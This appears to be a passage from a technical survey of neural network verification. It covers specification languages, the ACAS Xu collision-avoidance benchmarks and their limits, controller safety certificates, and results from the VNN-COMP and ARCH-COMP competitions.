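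Published accounts disagree about which arithmetic operations each version supports. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 lacked linear arithmetic and that version 2.0 handles non-linear operations, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so what it allowed depended in practice on each tool's parser. The grammar of version 2.0 allows any two expressions to be multiplied, including two outputs, but a verifier may be unable to solve the result.

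Version 2.0 of the format can still express only whether some assignment of inputs satisfies all the conditions. Monotonicity can be checked this way because a single pair of inputs that violates it is enough to refute it. A requirement such as "for every state there is a safe action" can't be, because refuting it means finding a state for which every action is unsafe. Specifications also can't refer to datasets, so a robustness benchmark still needs a separate specification for each image.

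### CAISAR and Vehicle

With CAISAR and Vehicle, people write a property in something close to mathematical notation, and the tool generates the verifier's queries. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both tools, present them as the two major attempts at a better specification language.

CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA List, builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Its users can load several networks and a dataset, apply a network to a vector, and feed one network's output into another. One example from Alberti and colleagues specifies, in nine lines, that the first outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 when their five inputs are between 0 and 1. CAISAR moves the parts of a specification that a verifier cannot accept into the network itself by editing its graph of operations, much as the extra layers did for monotonicity.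 It can then pass the result to nine existing verifiers without changing them. Older tools can therefore check relational properties, but the merged copies keep the disadvantages that version 2.0 was designed to avoid.

Vehicle has a stricter type system that includes the dimensions of each tensor, so it can reject a specification that gives a network an input of the wrong size. In Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, the running example is a car in a crosswind. Its network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, x and y, and returns a change in velocity. The network has to satisfy

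if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This condition puts inputs and outputs in the same inequality. Negating it gives two cases, because the expression inside the bars could be too high or too low, so Vehicle produces two queries. It also converts the readings to the scale on which the network was trained. A reading of r becomes (r + 4)/8, and the first query asks whether

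16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

is possible with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few people could look at those numbers and recognise the original requirement, which is a good argument for not writing them by hand.

Vehicle can also export the property to a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A proof by induction there shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever if the wind and the sensor error stay within stated limits. Vehicle can generate a loss function from the same specification to train the network to satisfy it.

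Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that Vehicle worked with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR. By June 2026 Vehicle was producing VNN-LIB 2.0 queries, which any tool that supports the new format should be able to read. Hard properties remain difficult to handle in both languages. Vehicle has to detect non-linear conditions and mixtures of "for every" and "there is" that its backends cannot handle, and report why it rejected them. Daggitt describes the method for translating specifications into queries as still partial.

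### The two relational ACAS Xu benchmarks

VNN-COMP adopted the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, quickly. In 2026 every main-track benchmark had a version in this format, and four of the six extended-track benchmarks existed only in it. Two of these four, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, test relational properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each has 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

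| Verifier | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: counterexample | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

Of the 13 verifiers in the competition, only these had listed results on either benchmark, and NNV had none for the isomorphic one. PyRAT's developers credit their success with the new format to bounds that track relations between inputs and between networks.

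All 50 monotonicity properties are false. Four verifiers found every counterexample and CORA missed three, so the benchmark barely separates the tools. It also doesn't test whether they can prove monotonicity, which is harder than finding violations and is the reason for treating two copies of the network as related. A verifier that only searched for violations could have received a full score. The benchmark would be more informative if it added regions of the input space where the networks are monotonic, or counted only violations above a certain size.

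The isomorphic benchmark is better balanced. Its name matches the VNN-LIB keyword for networks that share a structure but not their weights, so it presumably tests some form of equivalence. Individual verifiers proved between 28 and 46 properties. PyRAT proved more than Vibecheck but found none of the four counterexamples, so a single total would not show how differently the two tools performed.

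The competition report describes neither benchmark. Its tables give the number of proofs, but not how the paired networks are related, which inputs the properties cover or how far the outputs may differ. Any two networks count as equivalent if the tolerance is large enough, so without those details the 46 proofs are evidence about α,β-CROWN but not about the aircraft networks.

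## ACAS Xu and the limits of requirements on a single network

The aircraft networks behind those two relational benchmarks also make up the field's oldest benchmark. Its specifications are requirements on a controller, and two of the people who published them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks. This is therefore the benchmark that researchers are most likely to have chosen for what its specifications mean.

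ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a planned successor to the system that large airliners carry today. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no action is needed. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

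### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers scored each advisory in advance for each of 120 million situations and stored the 600 million scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the table took over 2 GB even after they had thinned it by a factor of 180. They wanted something under 120 MB that would run on existing aircraft computers, because certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

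They trained a network to reproduce the table. Minimising the ordinary squared error gave accurate scores but often changed their order, so the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the order raised this to 90–94%. The network needed only 2.4 MB, but evaluating it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second.

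Julian and colleagues therefore split the work among 45 small networks, only one of which runs in any given situation. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, of τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The 45 networks were slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

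The other five quantities are the inputs of each network:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

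Angles increase anticlockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. Each benchmark network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The small networks that Julian and colleagues describe have layers of 45. The best advisory has the highest score in the table but the lowest in the benchmark networks, which is easy to get wrong when writing a specification.

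### Ten properties and 186 instances

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, to check that the networks give no unnecessary turns, that their advice is consistent within a region, and that they order no strong turns while the aircraft are well separated in height. Three of them look like this, with any input not listed free to take its whole range:

| Property | Inputs | Required output |
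|---|---|---|
| φ1: distant and much slower intruder | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 |
| φ3: intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| φ5: near intruder approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | "strong right" has the lowest score |

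The competition checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The 2017 paper had 171. It left out φ2 for the nine networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and φ3 and φ4 for three of those nine, with τ at 60, 80 and 100 seconds. When the aircraft are at least a minute from being at the same height, "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer to an intruder straight ahead, which would explain leaving out φ3 and φ4. The same group later checked all four properties on all 45 networks, and the competition followed them. A counterexample on one of the 15 added instances correctly answers the query but does not necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

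### From days to under two minutes

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, settled 166 of the 171 original instances in about ten days of total computing time. The easier instances took minutes, with φ4 averaging about five minutes per network. Reluplex proved φ1 on 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It took 50 hours to settle φ6 on its single network and did not finish φ7, whose input box is the entire input space.

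By VNN-COMP 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, which the organisers chose so that all 186 would fit into six hours. (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* gives the same limit and the same 186 instances.) Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
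| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

All three leaders used graphics processors, but better hardware explains only part of the progress. nnenum proved all 139 true properties without a graphics processor, though it gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. The benchmark still separates basic verifiers from good ones, mostly through its true properties, but it no longer separates the best verifiers from each other.

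Most of the counterexamples matter little to an aircraft designer. Katz and colleagues had already found 36 of them, 35 for φ2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when a much slower intruder is far away. They later judged these violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when that was a turn. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives a method for counting violations and proves that they make up at least 2.35% of the φ2 region on one network, so they are not isolated points.

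Reluplex's remaining counterexample from 2017 was to φ8, which requires that when τ is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". This counterexample was more useful because it confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that the developers had seen in simulations and planned to correct by retraining.

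### Flying the networks in a closed loop

None of the ten properties says that the aircraft will not collide. That depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response to each, so an analysis has to treat the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this over the full range of speeds and headings, with assumptions that favour the system:

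- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows every advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors make no errors.

They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 ft apart horizontally and τ was zero, and searched backwards from all such states:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing height relative to each other.
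2. For each cell, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later under the advisory assigned to that cell.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks at each grid point. Keep only the states in which a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none do, the cell cannot be reached. If the search gets back to a distance above 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.
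5. Replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

The method only runs the networks, so their internal structure does not matter. Its proofs apply to a system that rounds its inputs, but the counterexamples that remain after the last step apply to the original networks.

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe, but usually found a counterexample within a minute. In one counterexample, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the slow ownship is still hit. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path when the system turns it back. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right", just as θ passes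 from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

Slowness alone does not make a collision with a faster aircraft unavoidable. In a head-on encounter at the extreme speeds, 100 and 1,200 ft/s, the two aircraft take about 47 seconds to close the distance of 60,760 ft. A strong turn moves the ownship about 1,900 ft off its original line within the first 30 seconds, which is more than enough to avoid a collision. The failure in the tail chase is worse, because doing nothing would have been safe.

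Such encounters are rare. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same assumptions. They saw about 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same height, and fewer than one per ten batches when the aircraft were changing height. A low average risk can justify using a collision avoidance system that sometimes fails. But the usual comparison of near collisions with and without the system can hide the ones that the system causes.

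The results also depend on speed. With the ownship restricted to 1,000–1,200 ft/s, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, but they found another collision at 950–1,000 ft/s. They also proved the system safe at fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, which earlier researchers had used to analyse a simpler set of networks.

These findings concern research networks based on an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the system's logic as large lookup tables, with networks as one proposed way to compress them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HCAS and VCAS, two related sets of open-source networks, as proof-of-concept work inspired by early prototypes. Bak and Tran did not test whether the lookup tables would cause the same collisions. They also took each advisory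 straight from a network, whereas the design Julian and colleagues describe adjusts the scores first, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. The collisions are therefore not evidence that aircraft using ACAS Xu are unsafe, but they show that the benchmark's properties guarantee little about the system these networks were meant for.

### How correct advice can end in a collision

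The properties cover little of the input space. By volume, φ1 applies to about 0.02% of it and φ3 to about one part in 40 million. Volume is a crude measure because some situations matter far more than others, but the situations in φ3 and φ5 are hardly the most important ones for avoiding a collision.

In φ3 the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship little more than 20 ft sideways in that time. No advisory can keep the aircraft 500 ft apart if they are at the same height, and if they are at different heights, one passes above the other whatever the network advises. φ5 applies to the network for τ = 0 at distances of 250 to 400 ft, and all those states already count as near mid-air collisions. A proof of either property shows that the network gives sensible advice when it is too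 late to help.

Even a property that applied earlier would constrain only one advisory at a time. φ3, for example, rules out "clear of conflict" but accepts any turn. Networks that alternated between strong left and strong right advisories every second would satisfy it, while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. Ruling this out requires a condition on the sequence of advisories, and several of the 45 networks produce that sequence, because the network in use changes with the previous advisory and τ.

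The jump at θ = ±π is easier to specify. The new version of VNN-LIB can express a relational property that requires a network to give the same advisory at θ = −π and θ = π when the other inputs are equal. Meeting this requirement would remove one likely cause of collisions but would not prove that no collisions can occur.

Katz and colleagues did not claim that their properties together ensured collision avoidance. They suggested checking for collision avoidance by combining their technique with an analysis of the aircraft's motion. The properties did work as tests of whether the networks reproduce sensible parts of the table, and checking φ8 exposed a real error.

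A property of a single network can even support a proof about the whole system if someone derives the property from the motion of the aircraft, as with the car in a crosswind. The proof identifies a set of safe states and, for each one, the advisories that keep the aircraft inside the set. A verifier then only has to check that the network picks one of these advisories in every safe state.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this approach to networks that avoid collisions by climbing or descending, building on an earlier proof of which vertical manoeuvres are safe. The verifier found whole regions of counterexamples. At these inputs, unlike at most violations of φ2, the network departs from advice already proved safe. The counterexamples do not necessarily all lead to collisions, since the proof may rule out some manoeuvres that would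 have turned out well, but an engineer has reason to examine every one.

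## Requirements taken from other applications

ACAS Xu is one of several competition benchmarks whose properties come from something people want a network to do. The table lists seven more, with α,β-CROWN's results at VNN-COMP 2026 as reported by Ladner and colleagues. No verifier scored higher than α,β-CROWN on any of them. The last column gives the number of verifiers that reached the top score, including α,β-CROWN.

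| Benchmark | Subject | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Verifiers with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor drone | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Collins RUL | remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| ml4acopf | power grids | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
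| NN4Sys | databases and video streaming | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | taxiing aircraft | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | no description | not given | 50 | 34 | 16 | 1 |

Only one of the 527 instances remained undecided. The best verifiers can decide such instances, so the value of the benchmarks now depends mostly on who wrote the requirements and what they changed to make the requirements verifiable.

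### Certificates for controllers

Checking that a controller respects every limit now does not show that the current state is safe, because the controller may be about to break one. Suppose a cart must stay at or below position p = 1 metre, and its controller can change its speed once every 0.1 seconds. At p = 0.95 with a speed of 1 metre per second, the cart is within the limit, but 0.1 seconds later it will be at p = 1.05 whatever the controller does.

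A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the next state is in the set whenever the current one is. If every state in such a set is also within the limits, then by induction a system that starts in the set stays within the limits forever. Proving this only requires reasoning about a single step.

Control engineers usually describe such a set with a certificate, a function V of the state. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that also shows that the system settles at a target state. It is zero there, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For example, if x becomes 0.5x at each step, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step divides it by four. For any c, the states with V(x) ≤ c form a forward invariant set, because V never increases.

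The cersyve benchmark comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Their certificate is a neural network V, trained so that V(x) ≤ 0 marks the safe states. Write h(x) ≤ 0 for the limits and f(x) for the next state under the controller. The certificate is valid if, for every x in the state space,

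V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0, and V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

They join the certificate, the controller and the dynamics into one network that returns V(x) and V(f(x)), which turns the second condition into an ordinary query. The verifier then searches for a state where the first output is at most zero and the second is positive. The query covers the whole state space, a box with two to six dimensions, whereas most benchmarks cover only small regions around data points. The induction also holds only if the next state stays inside that box. Neither condition requires this, so a user of the certificate has to establish it separately.

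A valid certificate can protect an unverified controller in practice. Before each action, a monitor computes the next state and evaluates V there. If V would be positive, the monitor substitutes the action of the backup controller for which the certificate was proved. Another group had used an unverified certificate in this way on a real four-legged robot. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a starting state that this certificate marked as safe but from which the robot's policy broke the distance limit around an obstacle.

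A certificate can meet both conditions and still be useless. If V is positive everywhere, the safe set is empty and both conditions hold trivially. Training can lead to this, because shrinking the safe set is an easy way to remove counterexamples. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore also used simulation to estimate the share of truly safe states that each verified certificate covers. It ranged from 96% for a pendulum to 40% for a robot arm and for a pole balanced on a cart. VNN-COMP scores only the proofs, so a certificate that covered no safe states would count as much as a useful one.

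The competition version has two certificates per task, one from initial training and one that the proposers then corrected using counterexamples. Correcting the robot arm's certificate took 15 rounds of verification. The 2026 edition had 12 networks and yielded six proofs and six counterexamples, as would be expected if all the corrected certificates are valid and all the others are not. SuperSimple found every counterexample but proved nothing, because its bounds over a whole state space are too loose without splitting.

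### Networks in place of physics

A pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and many verifiers can't handle the sine function. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore trained small ReLU networks to approximate any dynamics or limits that were not linear. The dynamics networks have two hidden layers of 32 units each. Only two of the nine tasks, a cart like the one above and a car keeping its lane, have both linear dynamics and linear limits. In the other seven, a proof applies to a learned approximation of the dynamics, the limits or both.

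LSNC-ReLU makes the same substitution. Its proposers, the developers of α,β-CROWN, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Earlier work on this problem used the true nonlinear dynamics, but for the benchmark they trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate them, so that ReLU is the only non-linearity in the combined network, which has only 275 parameters. Each specification requires the verifier to certify stability in a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

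A proof about the approximation does not automatically hold for the real system. Suppose the true next state can lie up to δ away from the one the network predicts, and V changes by at most K per unit of distance. If a verifier has proved V ≤ 0 at the predicted state, V at the true state can still be as high as Kδ. A system at the edge of the safe set may then step just outside it. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the set, so the induction fails at the first such step.

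The remedy is to prove more than the certificate needs. With K = 5 and δ = 0.01, the verifier would have to prove V ≤ −0.05 at every predicted state, which only requires changing the threshold in the query. Someone must also prove that the error stays within δ = 0.01 over the whole state space. A low average error on test data does not prove this, and a proof requires reasoning about the sine, which the substitution was supposed to avoid.

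Near the target state, a Lyapunov function V is almost zero and can decrease only slightly at each step, so close enough to the target, the decrease is smaller than any fixed margin. With an imperfect model, one can usually prove only that the drone gets close to its target and stays close. Proofs for rings have the same limitation because they leave out the states inside the innermost ring.

Yang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that it does not invalidate their benchmark, because one can treat the approximate system as the system under study. They could have kept the original equations and used verifiers built for nonlinear control systems, but chose approximations that fit the common tools. Their argument is sound for comparing verifiers, but the benchmark results still give an engineer no guarantee about a real quadrotor.

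LSNC-ReLU is surprisingly hard for verifiers given its size. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, while PyRAT found eight of the 12 counterexamples and NNV found nine. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that a new way of discarding parts of the search space cut problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions.

### The remaining life of aircraft parts

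Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. Airlines could use these estimates to service parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see them in flight. The input is a window of recent sensor readings, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and the output is the part's remaining useful life (RUL).

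The company's interest is in certification. Authorities have to approve safety-critical software before it flies, and part of the case for approval is that the software has no unintended functions. On that point the proposers cite *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report that Collins wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2023. They wrote three kinds of property:

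- Robustness: the estimate stays within bounds when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20% from a given point.
- If-then: when certain inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The monotonicity property can be checked with one copy of the network, although comparing two outputs normally requires two. One of the two inputs is a fixed point from the test data, so its output is already known, and the query only compares the network's other outputs with it. This makes the property weaker than full monotonicity. Suppose the network estimates 100 hours at the fixed point, 80 hours after 5% more wear and 90 hours after 10% more. Both later estimates are below 100, so the property holds, even though the estimate rises from 80 to 90 hours as wear increases.

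The if-then properties depend most on engineering knowledge, because somebody has to decide what lifetime to expect from given readings. A script generates the other two kinds from random points in the test data, much as in a robustness benchmark for images. None of the three kinds shows that the estimates are accurate.

The networks needed no simplification because verifiers already handle every type of layer in them. Perhaps for that reason, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good tools, seven of which solved all 62 instances. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples, and SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but gave only one correct "unsat" answer.

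### Limits on a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid. A prediction is useful only if the grid can carry it out, so the ml4acopf benchmark has four kinds of property:

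- The power arriving at each point of the grid matches the power leaving it.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Each voltage stays within its range.

These four requirements come from physics and equipment ratings, and a grid engineer would recognise them all. They are harder to check than to write down, because the power flowing along a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, so the proposers added a second part to the network that takes the predicted solution and computes how badly it violates each constraint. The specification then only has to compare that output with a threshold.

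This second part calculates the violation from the constraint's own formulas, unlike the learned model of the quadrotor, so the substitution does not weaken the guarantee. It does make verification harder, because the network now contains sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLUs. It also moves most of the requirement out of the specification file, where a reader would look for it, so a mistake in a power-flow formula would not be visible there.

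The numbers in the specifications are less closely tied to grids. The inputs vary around a demand profile that has a valid solution, but the proposers admit that this variation does not exactly match physical laws. They set the size of the variation and the permitted violation by testing whether PGD could easily find a counterexample. A proof therefore shows that the worst violation stays below a value that a simple attack failed to reach, and an operator would still have to decide whether that value is tolerable. It would be more informative to try several thresholds and report the smallest one that a verifier can prove.

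ml4acopf separates the tools well. α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties, Vibecheck 60, NeuralSAT 45 and PyRAT 34. The verifiers also found six counterexamples, although the proposers had tuned the instances to withstand their own attack.

### Networks inside computer systems

Besides learned indexes for databases, NN4Sys contains cardinality estimators, which predict how many records a query will return, and adaptive bitrate networks, which choose the quality of a video stream. The developers of α,β-CROWN and two researchers at Northeastern University proposed the benchmark. It requires bounded prediction errors, and monotonicity for the cardinality and bitrate networks. In an index, a bound on the error limits how far from the predicted position the database may have to search.

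Database researchers originally designed the learned index as a tree of small networks. The first network makes a rough prediction, which the system uses to choose a second network to make the final one. Verifiers had no convenient way to handle this choice, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job, and proofs about that network do not apply to the tree.

The tree could probably be restored now. For each second network, a query can check whether some key makes the first network choose it and also makes its prediction wrong by too much. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this query, which involves two networks with the same input and no switch.

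All 194 properties are true, so the benchmark can't test whether a verifier finds counterexamples, and a program that always answered "unsat" would get full marks. It does test how well verifiers handle large networks, since its networks have up to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all of the properties, PyRAT proved 163, and NNV proved 31.

### Replacing a controller and bounding the error

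LinearizeNN comes from verification researchers at Stony Brook University who wanted to analyse an aircraft moving along a taxiway at a steady speed. Its controller steers by camera images, which a generator network draws from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. The combined network is too complicated for most methods that analyse motion, so the researchers divided its inputs into regions and replaced it in each region with a linear formula plus an allowance for error. The verifier has to prove that the network's output really stays within that allowance:

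A·x + b + lower error ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper error.

Their version of VNN-LIB could not express this inequality because it contains both the input x and the output f(x). To express an exact equivalent, they added a skip connection, which copies the inputs straight to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that does the subtraction. For example, if the formula for one input is −0.5x with an allowance of 0.02, the new layer computes f(x) + 0.5x, and the specification requires a result between −0.02 and 0.02.

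This property is a lemma for a proof about the aircraft's motion, not an operational requirement. The proof can use the linear formulas in place of the controller because their error has a proven bound. LSNC-ReLU and cersyve lack such a bound for their learned dynamics. LinearizeNN is now of little use for comparing verifiers in the competition. Nine verifiers, including SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers rest on sampling, solved all 60 instances.

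Much less is known about the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which first appeared in 2026. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed but slows it to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. The benchmark has one network and 50 specifications, available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and its file name includes the words "non linear". Ladner and colleagues had received no description from the proposers, so a reader can't tell what proving a specification means or whether the properties came from a car maker, a textbook or a script.

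Its results show that α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property was both "proved" and "refuted", yet none of the three tools received a penalty. The most likely cause is a counterexample so close to the threshold that rounding determines whether it counts.

### Verifying the closed loop

Ruling out a collision between two cars or two aircraft requires an analysis of the closed loop. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five tools worked on 12 problems. One of them, NNV, did not take part the next year, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the other four tools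 on the same problems. The organisers do not rank the entrants.

Cruise control is one of the 12. Two cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the speed of the following car, which is about 52 metres at the start. A small network sets that car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. A typical tool works as follows:

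1. Start with the set of all permitted positions and speeds.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output over that set.
3. From the equations of motion, enclose every state that the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds with an output in those bounds.
4. Check that the whole enclosure respects the safe distance, and repeat from the new set until five seconds have passed.

The second step is the kind of calculation that VNN-COMP tests. Here it happens 50 times, and each enclosure contains some states that can't occur. The next repetition has to allow for these states too, so small errors in the bounds can grow. CORA proved the cruise control property in about three seconds, but failed on a spacecraft docking problem where its enclosures kept expanding, even though the simulated flights looked stable. Slightly loose bounds might still let a verifier prove most single-network properties, but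 could make a long closed-loop analysis fail.

Closed-loop proofs have their own limits. The cruise control proof covers five seconds of one braking manoeuvre, with each car's initial speed within a range of 0.2 metres per second. A cersyve-style certificate covers every state in a large set for all time, but often for approximate dynamics. The ARCH-COMP problems use the stated equations of motion, but only for a short time and from a small starting set.

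Sometimes the starting set has to shrink further. CORA proved that a network can balance a pole on a cart only after its developers reduced the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which left 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, of the original volume. CORA's overview of results records this problem as a success with only an asterisk, which is easy to misread.

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance problem, related to ACAS Xu, in which simplifying the requirement can change the result. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond to most advisories with one of several accelerations. The requirement covers every choice, but three choices at each of ten steps would give about 59,000 sequences, so tools may instead assume either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. From an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet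 per second, CORA proved the aircraft safe under the first assumption and found a near collision under the second.

Even the less favourable assumption does not cover every pilot. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closer in the next second isn't necessarily the most dangerous over ten seconds, because it may trigger better advice soon after.

Tools can also analyze different versions of a system. In most of these problems, the network's output stays constant until the next sample, but immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed different results on two of the 12 problems to this difference. When times or success rates are compared, immrax has therefore sometimes solved a related problem instead of the same one.

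The competition also provides some evidence that training matters as much as the verifier. In one problem, a robot must steer around an obstacle, and there are two controllers of the same size to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one whose training allowed for uncertainty in the robot's state.

### Compromises that recur

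Properties taken from applications can include conditions that norm balls do not. For example, a set such as V(x) ≤ 0 is defined by the network's own output, so the verifier has to start from a large box and find the relevant part of it. This difficulty can matter more than the size of the network. Only two verifiers proved anything on LSNC-ReLU, which has 275 parameters, whereas eight proved at least 90 of the 100 MetaRoom instances, on networks with 466,000 parameters or more. A developer who tested a tool only on image classifiers would not discover that it struggles with such conditions.

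Counterexamples to a certificate are also more useful than safeNLP counterexamples, which may not correspond to any sentence. When a certificate fails, the counterexample is a state from which the modelled system leaves its safe set, and engineers can retrain on that state.

Some of the proposers' changes preserve the original requirement better than others. Adding a layer that computes a constraint, as in ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, preserves the requirement as long as the layer is correct. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes some of these layers unnecessary. Replacing the physics or the network is a more serious change, because the proof is then about the replacement. MetaRoom's box of pixel ranges is a milder change, since it still covers the camera's motion. A proof that uses a learned model of a quadrotor doesn't cover the real quadrotor until someone bounds the model's error.

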